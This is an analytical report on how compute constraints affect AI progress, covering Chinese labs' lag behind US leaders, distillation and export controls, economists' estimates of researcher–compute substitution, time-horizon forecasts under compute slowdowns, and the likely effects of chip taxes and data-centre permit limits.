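According to Epoch AI, a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the output of the leaders' models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the lab with less compute more than it helps the leaders, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both sides double their efficiency.

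DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million for a Llama model of similar quality. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* takes this as a sign that better methods could keep progress going even if compute stopped growing. But Meta was not the leader in 2024, so the elevenfold difference overstates DeepSeek's advantage over OpenAI. DeepSeek also used H800s, which Nvidia could sell legally until October 2023, so V3 shows little about what labs can do under the tighter rules that followed.

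A shortage of compute probably encourages labs to use it more efficiently. A new design that fails wastes less compute when the training run is small, so Epoch thinks labs with less compute may take more risks. But richer labs can run more experiments, and they pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. American labs can also use the methods DeepSeek publishes. Epoch concludes that if any labs have an advantage in inventing new methods, it is the richer ones.

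Chinese labs can copy American methods by reading papers, hiring people from American companies and working out what their rivals must have done. But a lab that learns a new method on the day a rival releases a model still needs perhaps three months to train its own, and the rival keeps improving in the meantime. Richer labs can copy poorer ones too, so Epoch doubts that copying favours the poorer labs much.

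*Training on the leaders' output.* Distillation meets Epoch's test because only labs that are behind gain much from a stronger model's answers. It also needs little data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to transfer R1's abilities to smaller models. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude, if Anthropic's accusation is right and each exchange was about 10,000 tokens long. Epoch estimates a several-fold saving from distillation, which is consistent with the factor of two to eight that the lag calculation leaves unexplained, but the estimate is too vague to be strong evidence.

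Distillation also makes some test scores misleading. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen models, the results depended heavily on the benchmark.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
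| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The model with 7 billion active parameters scored nearly as high as R1 on MATH but almost a third lower on GPQA. A trailing lab that distils heavily will therefore look closer to the frontier on tests of well-practised skills than on tests that need broad knowledge. The longer lags on furniture assembly and hacking would fit this pattern, as does V3.2's gap in world knowledge, although some tests may simply be harder to catch up on than others.

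Smuggled and rented chips help to explain why the gap in training compute is 10- or 20-fold instead of larger. They are not a further explanation for the small lag, because estimates of training compute already include the operations a lab ran on them. DeepSeek reportedly used smuggled Blackwell chips, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia H200 Exports Boost Odds*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that with no exports and no smuggling, the US would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power made in 2026 as China. Chinese labs have faced a fairly mild shortage compared with what the rules were meant to achieve.

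### The tighter squeeze of late 2026

Two changes in 2026 removed some of this help. OpenAI and Anthropic got better at detecting distillation, and Anthropic said in September that it had traced nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges to Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. On 19 November, the new American rule on remote access took effect. It covers any overseas data centre that gives a Chinese company more computing power than about 750 H100s.

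Early reports suggest that both changes matter. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, partly because of the safeguards against distillation, according to sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One source thought the new rule could delay the release until 2027. Another said Moonshot had turned to distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design.

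Chan told VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that he expected losing access to the leaders' output to hurt post-training and so slow updates soon. He expected losing rented chips to hurt the large pre-training runs behind the next flagship models. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are less exposed than smaller labs because they have other income and are thought to have stockpiled Nvidia chips. Even so, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that training Tencent's next models would probably take longer.

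Chinese chips can replace some of the computing power lost to export controls, but training on them takes much longer. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a model called LongCat on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham finds the claim plausible and estimates that the run used about 10²⁵ FLOP and took 33 days, though independent tests place LongCat well below the leading models. He also estimates that a run the size of Kimi K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, compared with about five days on the same number of Nvidia's GB300s. Experiments and other work on the model would need several times as much compute as the run itself, so the project would occupy such a cluster for much of a year. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, which will show whether training on them works for a lab near the frontier.

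The clearest prediction is for Moonshot, which has released a major model every six months since July 2025 and rents much of its training compute overseas. A person who knows its operations said the interval could grow to 12 months or more if Moonshot lost all of that compute, which would push Kimi K4 from early 2027 to around the middle of the year. If Moonshot would otherwise have been four to seven months behind the leaders, a delay of about six months would put K4 roughly 10 to 13 months behind on release, close to what the formula predicts for a gap of 10 to 20 times. The source may have an interest in making the rule look harsh, and the Commerce Department could still grant licences to Moonshot's suppliers.

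## Statistical and model-based estimates of the effect of compute on progress

The formula for the Chinese labs' lag counted better methods and more computing power as separate sources of progress. But labs find better methods by running experiments, so a lack of chips can slow both. Economists have tried to measure this effect with equations they normally use for factories and industrial research. Their answers differ enormously, mostly because they make different assumptions about what research needs.

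### Can researchers replace chips?

A lab that is short of chips can hire more researchers, who might design better experiments or drop the least useful ones. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how well researchers can replace chips. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a lab can make up for a lack of one with more of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and whichever is scarcer holds research back. If σ is 0, a lab needs them in fixed proportions, so a lab short of chips gains nothing from extra researchers.

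Parker Whitfill of MIT and Cheryl Wu of Yale made the first estimate for AI labs, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They assume that a lab's methods improve at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = θ × *A*^φ × *F*(*K*, *L*)^λ,

where *A* is the quality of the methods, *K* is research compute and *L* is staff. The exponent φ describes whether ideas get easier or harder to find as methods improve, λ allows for waste when many people work in parallel, and θ is a constant. *F* combines people and chips into one measure of research effort, with γ as the weight on compute:

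*F*(*K*, *L*) = [γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Outsiders can't observe research effort. They don't need to if each lab buys the cheapest mix of people and chips for the research it wants to do, because then the last dollar spent on staff adds as much as the last dollar spent on chips. This gives

ln(*K*/*L*) = σ ln(*w*/*r*) + constant,

where *w* is the wage and *r* the price of a unit of compute. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the price of compute and labs respond with 10 per cent more compute per employee, σ is 1.

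The data are reported as 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, although the years listed for each lab add up to 25. Headcounts come from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Some wages come from financial statements, and the rest from job adverts and salary websites. Compute prices are cloud rental rates.

On these data, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between staff and compute is 2.58, so the two look like strong substitutes. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and labs bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose.

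Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version. A useful test may have to grow along with the models, so they replaced *K* in the formula with the number of frontier-scale experiments a lab can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute, *T*. The equation becomes

ln(*K*/*L*) = σ ln(*w*/*r*) + (1−σ) ln *T* + constant.

The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a value of zero means that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

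An invented example shows how the same behaviour can produce both results. Suppose wages stay flat, the price of compute falls to a quarter of its earlier level, the largest training run grows a hundredfold, and a lab gives each employee 30 times as much research compute. Measured in raw compute, the relative price fell fourfold and compute per employee rose 30-fold, so σ is ln 30 / ln 4, or about 2.5. But an experiment at frontier scale now costs 25 times as much, and the lab runs only 0.3 times as many per employee, so σ is about 0.4. Whether chips and people are substitutes therefore depends on whether research needs raw compute or experiments near the size of the largest model.

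If the raw-compute version had been right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed σ much, so the change counts against that version. But the data behind the second version are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. With *K* fixed at *T*/3, training compute appears on both sides of the second equation and research compute drops out. The equation then measures only how staff numbers moved with relative wages for a given size of training run. It appears to explain 98 per cent of the variation, largely because training compute is on both sides. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate could be badly wrong, since it in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

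The ratio of research to training compute is also doubtful. Their training figures cover released models, and the final training runs for those models took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Research compute may therefore have been about nine times the training figure instead of a third of it. An error that stayed the same every year would not affect the estimates, because the constant would absorb it. If the ratio changed as chips got cheaper, both estimates would be off.

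Both equations also assume that labs could buy as much compute as they wanted at the going price, but in the shortage of 2023 they couldn't. They had fewer chips per employee than they would have chosen, which makes them look less responsive to prices than they were and tends to lower the estimate of σ.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different samples and methods.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier-scale experiments |
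|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards (16) | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 (23) | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only (11) | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below 1, whereas 2.58 is above it, and the estimate for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out a value below 1. The evidence for substitutes is therefore weaker than the 2.58 estimate suggests.

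The value of σ matters much more for large changes in compute than for small ones. The table applies the formula to a lab that changes its experiment compute while keeping its staff and the size of its training runs fixed, assuming that people and chips start with equal weight and that λ is 1.

| σ | Research speed with 40% less compute | With 90% less | With ten times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 79% | 46% | 4.6 times |
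| 1 | 77% | 32% | 3.2 times |
| 0 | 60% | 10% | No change |

A lab that got 30,000 chips instead of 50,000 would lose about a fifth of its research speed if σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, were 1 or 2.58. The loss would be much larger only if compute and labor were near-perfect complements. But in that case the lab could train a smaller model, so that each frontier-scale experiment used less compute and it could run as many as before.

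### Would strong complements have stalled progress already?

If researchers and chips are complements, adding just one of them can speed up research only up to a limit. With equal weights on the two, unlimited researchers and a fixed number of chips would speed up research by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this limit for a range of values of σ.

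| σ | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | No limit |

A well-known estimate for American manufacturing is about 0.7. The formula is symmetrical, so the same ceiling would apply to a lab that got unlimited chips but hired no more staff.

The history of AI seems to rule out a σ of about 0.7, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers. By rough estimates, the compute available for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold since 2012, while the number of people working on frontier AI has grown 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two inputs were equally important in 2012 and σ was about 0.7, chips would now be so plentiful relative to people that ten times as many chips would speed up research by only about 2 per cent, and a sensible lab would spend less than 2 per cent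 of its research budget on them. But labs spend more on research compute than on salaries, and they keep asking for more.

Defenders of complementarity answer that the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, not raw compute. The largest training runs have grown about as fast as labs' total compute, so this number has hardly changed, while the effective amount of research labour has perhaps grown tenfold. With the same σ of 0.7, a lab in that position would spend around 70 per cent of its research budget on compute, which is close to what labs do spend. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. On this view, labs have had to buy ever more chips to keep running the same number of near-frontier experiments.

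Forethought objects that this argument implies a slowdown in algorithmic progress that hasn't happened. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than ten years ago. But the number of tests each lab can run may matter more than the world total. A lab that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still run 500 tests, each using a thousandth of its compute, and have half left over. Fewer labs can do this now, and if they share fewer results than academics used to, progress could slow later.

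*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes an imaginary company with the same compute as a normal lab but a fifth of the staff, each working 50 times more slowly. Anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a lab with more and faster researchers to make much more. The argument works only if the balance of staff and compute at today's labs isn't special. It may be, because labs choose how many people and chips to have. The slow company would have more chips than its staff could use, whereas researchers at real labs ask for more.

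Strong complementarity in raw compute is therefore hard to believe. Milder complementarity in large experiments fits the history reasonably well, but so does a σ of 1. Forethought's guess amounts to a σ between about 0.83 and 1, which means a fixed supply of chips would become a hard limit only after a great deal of extra labour.

Whitfill and Wu co-authored the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. New data may not help much, because staff at frontier labs have recently grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. When both grow at similar rates, it is hard to tell what would happen if only one did. Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, with twice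 the compute and with both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still mentions that experiments may be a bottleneck but leaves this out of its model.

### Halving the growth of compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, started from trends instead of prices. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and OpenAI's R&D compute also grew at a steady rate. They linked these two trends in four steps.

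1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, the product of training compute *T* and the efficiency of the methods *A*. If 1 per cent more effective compute lengthens the horizon by ε per cent, the horizon grows at ε times the sum of the growth rates of *T* and *A*.
2. Methods improve at a yearly rate proportional to *K*^α/*A*^β. Here *K* is experiment compute, α is the compute exponent, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.
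3. That rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. Methods must therefore grow at α/β times the growth rate of experiment compute.
4. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of R&D compute, everything grows in step with the total. The horizon's growth rate is then ε(1 + α/β) times that of R&D compute.

Since ε, α and β are constants, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues put ε at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI's returns to research, α/β, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles about every 6.8 months, close to the observed seven. If compute only doubles each year, which is half that growth rate, the horizon takes about 13.6 months to double.

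The result that compute drives progress depends mostly on step 2, and it is partly built in, because that step assumes that experiment compute is the only input into better methods. Whitfill and colleagues say they made this assumption because it was plausible and kept the mathematics simple. When they add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. In that calculation, OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. If staff tripled every year and compute quadrupled, the same formula would give a cut of about 36 per cent.

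AI systems that do research could further weaken the link between compute and progress. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would start to sustain itself, without more compute or staff, if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive after a gain of 16 points, or about 9 per cent a point. That is below the threshold and probably too high, so progress in 2026 still seems to have depended on growing inputs. The productivity gain per point is probably rising, though, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. As AI does more of the research, a chip shortage also reduces the research labour available.

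#### The check on Llama and Qwen

The theory holds only if ε is constant, so that each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose models differ in size but use nearly the same methods. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. Some of the Llama figures came from running METR's tasks, though with less care than usual.

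A single slope explained 90.6 per cent of the variation in horizons within the families, across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute. The largest models did slightly worse than the fit predicted. Meta had trained every Llama model on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size. When Whitfill and colleagues counted only the compute that a run with the ideal balance of model size and data would have needed to reach the same prediction error, the share of variation explained rose to 94.9 per cent.

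This is reasonable support for step 1, though it comes from only two model families. It doesn't support step 2, because comparing models built with the same methods can't show how labs found those methods. At a slope of 0.454, ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times longer. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares models from different generations and finds a factor of about five, but newer models also benefit from better methods. If the 2.8 figure is right, methods improved about 3.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. Neither comparison can show whether the extra compute caused that improvement.

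#### The forecast and what happened next

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information published in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at nearly its old pace until about 2028 and much more slowly afterwards. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives an independent reason to expect a slowdown.

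On the old trend, AI would complete tasks that take a skilled person a month, with 50 per cent reliability, in 2029. With the slowdown, it would do so in 2033. The same milestone at 80 per cent reliability would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require happens after the slowdown begins. If the slowdown begins in 2028, progress that would take one year on the old trend takes about five, which implies that compute then grows at roughly a fifth of its former rate. The forecasts also depend on ε staying constant. When Whitfill and colleagues let it shrink with scale, a possibility for which the largest Llama models provide tentative evidence, the delay to week-long tasks rose from two years to seven.

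So far, progress has been faster than forecast. METR's later measurements show horizons doubling about every three months since 2024, more than twice as fast as before. Compute growth would have had to rise from fourfold to about 25-fold a year to explain this alone, but OpenAI's compute kept roughly quadrupling each year. Something else sped up progress, most likely the new training techniques behind reasoning models. A temporary burst like this doesn't refute the long-run formula, which describes only a steady state, but it shows that compute growth can be a poor guide to progress for several years.

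The one-month milestone may now come before the slowdown starts. A working month is about 170 hours, between three and four doublings beyond the 16 hours that Claude Mythos Preview had reached by the spring of 2026. A model would reach the milestone by early 2027 at the recent pace of doubling, and by about spring 2028 even at the older, slower pace. It may be impossible to tell exactly when that happens, because METR's current tests only measure up to 16 hours. METR (2026) also points out that reaching the milestone wouldn't mean AI could take over all month-long tasks, because some work needs a success rate above 98 per cent.

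OpenAI has also committed to spending about three times as much on compute in 2026 as it did in 2025, which will buy somewhat more than three times as many operations because chips improve. This increase roughly matches the steep growth the forecast already included for the years before 2028, so it can't show whether the later slowdown will happen. If OpenAI spends more in 2028 to 2030 than it projected, the predicted delays will be shorter.

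### A sudden tenfold cut

A 2026 simulation using a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model estimated the effect of a cut in compute rather than slower growth. In the simulation, a lab's R&D compute fell by nine-tenths and stayed at that level, with the cut spread evenly over experiments, AI researchers and training runs. Progress became about six times slower in the median case, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The model assumes that software is already doing much of the research when the cut happens. When the cut came two years before AI could fully take over coding, the slowdown was closer to five times.

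The estimate depends on how the simulation treats compute that the lab has already used. A lab that loses its chips keeps its best model and can train it further. If the simulation removed nine-tenths of the lab's past training, capabilities would wrongly drop overnight. But if it multiplied all past training by each new improvement in methods, the lab would benefit from better methods without spending any compute to apply them. The simulation avoids both errors by applying each improvement only to training done after its discovery.

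The main result takes only a few lines of algebra. Let *E* be the effective compute built into the lab's best model, *T* the training compute it now uses each year and *S* the efficiency of its methods. Then:

- *E* grows by *T* × *S* a year, so its growth rate is *g* = *TS*/*E*.
- *S* grows at a rate proportional to *K*^α/*S*^β, as in the previous model.

Compare the lab with an identical one that keeps all its compute, at the moment when each reaches the same capability *E*. Let *N* be the factor by which the cut slows progress, and let the smaller lab's methods be *s* times as efficient as the larger lab's were at that point. Training compute is ten times lower and methods are *s* times better, so

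*N* = 10/*s*.

Once compute is flat, *E* and *S* settle down to the same growth rate. Research is slower by 10^α because of the missing experiments, and by a further *s*^β because the smaller lab has already found more of the easy improvements. So

*N* = 10^α × *s*^β.

Substituting *s* = 10/*N* from the first equation into the second gives *N*^(1+β) = 10^(α+β), or

*N* = 10^((α+β)/(1+β)).

With α = 0.4 and β = 1, the formula gives *N* = 5, and the smaller lab's methods are twice as good as the larger lab's were at the same capability. Training is five times slower because the smaller lab has a tenth of the compute but methods twice as good. Research is also five times slower, because having less compute for experiments slows it about 2.5 times and the extra progress already made makes it twice as hard. If ideas don't get harder to find (β = 0), the slowdown is only 10^α. If they get harder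 extremely fast, better methods can't help and the slowdown approaches the full ten times.

Progress takes time to settle at this pace. Just after the cut, *T* is ten times lower and *S* hasn't changed, so progress slows tenfold. It then recovers as methods improve faster than the model's effective compute grows, until the two rates are equal.

The formula agrees with the simulation at both extremes, but a median of six requires particular values of α and β. Nobody observes β directly, but it can be inferred from history, because in steady growth it equals the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of methods. The next table assumes that experiment compute has tripled each year and ignores growth in staff. Including staff growth would raise β and therefore the slowdown. Estimates of progress in methods collected by Cunningham and colleagues range from 1.5-fold a year for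 small models to tenfold a year when post-training is included.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Slowdown if α = 0.22 | If α = 0.40 | If α = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.2 times | 5.1 times | 7.6 times |
| 3-fold | 2.3 times | 3.7 times | 6.3 times |
| 10-fold | 2.0 times | 3.1 times | 5.6 times |

An α of 0.4, about what the polls of researchers suggest for frontier staff, gives a slowdown of roughly four with the usual threefold figure for progress in methods. That is near the bottom of the simulation's range. A slowdown of six needs either much slower progress in methods or an α of about two-thirds. The higher α is consistent with the AI Futures Model, in which experiments become the main limit once AI can write nearly all the code, so the effective α rises. The simulated lab is therefore more dependent on compute than the labs of 2020 to 2026 probably were, and six shouldn't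 be used as an estimate of how much a tenfold shortage would have slowed progress in those years.

The model probably understates the slowdown by treating AI progress as a single training run that never has to start again. Labs sometimes redesign an AI model and train it from scratch, which takes far longer with a tenth of the compute. But the model may overstate the slowdown by spreading the cut evenly across uses, because a real lab could protect the use it valued most.

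### Methods that need scale

All of these calculations assume that better methods multiply a lab's compute by the same factor at any scale, which may be too simple. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that pre-training methods improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. Some improvements evidently help only in large training runs.

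Cunningham and colleagues show what this could mean by comparing the usual assumption with an extreme alternative. Let *A* again stand for methods and *T* for training compute, and suppose both have reached 100 in some unit.

| What happens next | Capability if it equals *A* × *T* | Capability if it equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T* |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Methods and compute both grow tenfold | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
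| Methods grow tenfold, compute stays flat | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Data from years when methods improved while compute grew can't show which column is closer to the truth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes the same point about existing estimates of the returns to research. Gains attributed to better software may have come from growing compute, or have been possible only because of it. If the right-hand column is closer to the truth, some of the threefold yearly improvement in methods would disappear once compute stopped growing, and the tenfold cut would slow progress by more than the formula predicts.

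Labs can escape part of this problem if small experiments reveal which methods will work at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* treats whether they do as a central point of disagreement about whether software could advance quickly on a fixed stock of chips. The transformer's original experiments were tiny, which is one piece of evidence that software could. Gundlach's figures suggest that much of the ordinary yearly improvement is harder to separate from scale.

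## What the evidence implies for the effect of higher costs

The estimates in the previous section start with a lab that has less compute and work out how much slower it goes. A tax on chips, or a jump in the price of memory, comes one step earlier. It changes the price of compute, and the lab then decides how much less to buy. The effect on progress is therefore the product of two responses:

effect of price on progress = (effect of price on compute used) × (effect of compute on progress).

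Suppose a 1 per cent price rise makes a lab buy 0.5 per cent less compute (a price elasticity of demand, ε, of 0.5), and 1 per cent less compute slows its research by 0.4 per cent (a compute exponent, *a*, of 0.4). The price rise then slows research by 0.2 per cent. For larger changes, if the price is multiplied by *m*, the lab's research speed is multiplied by *m*^(−ε*a*).

Evidence that compute limits progress, such as rationed experiments, late training runs and the lag of Chinese labs, helps to show what happens to a lab with less compute. It doesn't show how much less compute a lab would buy if the price rose. A lab that is desperate for chips would cut its purchases very little, so it is consistent to believe both that compute is the main limit on AI progress and that taxing it would hardly slow AI down.

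### A lab with a fixed budget

If a lab spends the same amount on compute whatever the price, its price elasticity is 1. After a 25 per cent price rise, it buys a fifth less compute, like the open-market lab in the first section. The table compares this with the effect of the same price rise at other elasticities.

| Price elasticity of the lab's demand | Fall in compute | Slowdown at an exponent of 0.43 | Slowdown at 0.78 |
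|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pays any price) | None | None | None |
| 0.5 | 11% | 5% | 8% |
| 1 (fixed budget) | 20% | 9% | 16% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% | 29% |

The exponent of 0.43 comes from the polls behind *AI 2027* and covers only the search for better methods. The exponent of 0.78 also includes the loss from smaller training runs, and corresponds to the simulated sixfold slowdown after a tenfold cut in compute (10^0.78 ≈ 6). A fourfold slowdown is probably more accurate for the labs of 2020 to 2026. It gives an exponent of 0.6, which means the fixed-budget lab progresses about 13 per cent more slowly.

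These slowdowns fade if the lab's budget keeps growing. If a lab's compute grows fourfold a year and a single price rise cuts it by 20 per cent, the lab gets back to its old level in ln 1.25 / ln 4 ≈ 0.16 years, or about two months. From then on it has the compute it would otherwise have had about two months earlier, so its progress can't fall more than about two months behind.

Higher costs would cause a lasting slowdown only if the price of computing power kept climbing. For the same budget to buy threefold growth in computing power each year instead of fourfold, the price would have to rise by a third each year relative to what it would otherwise have been. By Whitfill and colleagues' formula, time horizons would then grow about a fifth more slowly.

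### Who pays a tax when chips are scarce

A tax on chips raises the price that labs pay by the full amount of the tax only if suppliers can easily make fewer chips or sell them elsewhere. How the tax burden is split between labs and suppliers depends on the price elasticities of supply, εs, and demand, εd.

1. A tax of *t* per cent opens a gap between what buyers pay and what sellers keep. The rise in the buyers' price plus the fall in the sellers' price equals *t*.
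2. Buyers cut their purchases by εd times the rise in their price. Sellers cut their sales by εs times the fall in theirs.
3. Every chip bought is a chip sold, so the two cuts must be equal, and εd × rise = εs × fall.

Solving these equations gives the buyers' share of the tax, εs/(εs + εd).

Suppose sellers respond to a 10 per cent fall in price by supplying only 1 per cent less, so εs is 0.1, and buyers have an elasticity of 1. Buyers then bear 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent, of the tax. A 25 per cent tax would raise their price by about 2 per cent and cut their compute by the same percentage. Progress would slow by roughly 1 to 2 per cent, about a tenth as much as in the fixed-budget case, and most of the tax would come out of sellers' margins. The 0.1 is illustrative rather than measured, though it is plausible for a few months when factories are running at full capacity.

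The formula also assumes that the price settles where supply meets demand. In 2023 it didn't, and buyers had to queue. A seller who charges less than buyers are willing to pay can add the tax to the bill and still sell everything, so in that kind of market the labs might pay the tax after all. But they would still get the same number of chips, because the money they spent on the tax couldn't have bought more.

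A tax on frontier labs alone would cut their compute much more than a tax on all buyers, because sellers could rent to somebody else. Suppose the labs use 40 per cent of the world's AI compute, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of less than half, and other users also have an elasticity of demand of 1. Other users would rent more as the labs offered less, so the elasticity of supply to the labs would be (0.1 + 0.6 × 1)/0.4 = 1.75. The labs would bear 1.75/2.75, or 64 per cent, of the tax, and a 25 per cent tax would cut their compute by about 13 per cent instead of 2 per cent. The world's total supply would barely change, since the chips would move to advertising systems, cloud customers and smaller developers.

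### Limits on power and permits

A government that refuses permits for data centres, or a grid that can't connect them, reduces the quantity of compute directly, so the loss can be calculated without estimating how buyers respond to price. The price then rises because the same buyers compete for less compute, and the owners of sites that already have power and permits collect the increase.

Such limits are a real possibility. In April 2026 legislators in Maine voted to ban the construction of data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill. Lawmakers in more than ten other states were considering similar measures, according to an Economist article reprinted in Hindustan Times. By one count, local opposition and lawsuits blocked or delayed $156 billion of American projects in 2025. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated that a gigawatt of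 capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to The Information. At that price, the affected projects add up to about three gigawatts, more than OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. Many of them may still go ahead later or elsewhere.

Frontier labs would probably lose a smaller share of their compute than the average user. For example, if labs bought 40 per cent of all compute and had a price elasticity of 0.5, while everyone else had an elasticity of 1.5, a cap that cut total compute by 20 per cent would raise the price by about 23 per cent. The labs would then use 10 per cent less compute, and other users 27 per cent less.

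A lab whose power is capped can also gain computing power from better chips. OpenAI's figures imply about 500,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2023 and nearly 900,000 two years later, an increase of roughly a third each year. A lab with no new power could keep growing at about that rate by replacing old chips, though at considerable expense. That is much slower than OpenAI's fourfold annual growth.

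A limit on permits doesn't reduce computing power while chips are the tighter limit. Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis told the Economist in the spring of 2026 that there weren't enough chips to fill the data centres then being built. A modest cut in permits at that time would have prevented the construction of some buildings that would otherwise have stood empty.

### How quickly supply can respond

The split of a tax between buyers and sellers changes as suppliers get time to adjust. The table lists all of Epoch AI's lead times by scale of investment.

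| What limits the expansion | Investment by one lab | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

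To upgrade a factory, a chipmaker waits 12 to 18 months for ASML's machines, then needs time to install them and get most of the factory's chips to work. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a new factory takes two to three years. Epoch's estimate, which includes permits and preparation, is longer. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Epoch is unsure how far spending more money can shorten these times.

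A supplier can't undo these investments quickly either. Once a data centre is full of chips, its owner earns more by renting them out at a reduced rate than by switching them off. A tax would therefore have little effect on existing chips and would mainly affect how many new ones suppliers make. The next table shows the possible effects of a 25 per cent tax on all chips, assuming a demand elasticity of 1. The supply elasticities are guesses chosen to match the order of Epoch's lead times.

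| Time after the tax begins | What suppliers can change | Assumed supply elasticity | Buyers' share of the tax | Fall in compute | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few months | Almost nothing | 0.1 | 9% | 2% | 1–2% |
| One to two years | Data centres | 0.5 | 33% | 7% | 3–6% |
| About three years | Upgraded factories | 2 | 67% | 14% | 6–11% |
| Five years or more | New factories | Unlimited | 100% | 20% | 9–16% |

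The last row repeats the fixed-budget case. A tax introduced during a shortage would have most of its effect years later, because companies would build fewer factories. Chipmakers already invest cautiously, as the comparison with the cloud companies' spending showed, and a tax that cut their earnings would give them another reason to hold back. But a supplier with a very large profit margin could absorb the tax for years and still find new capacity worth building. In that case, the later rows would overstate the effect.

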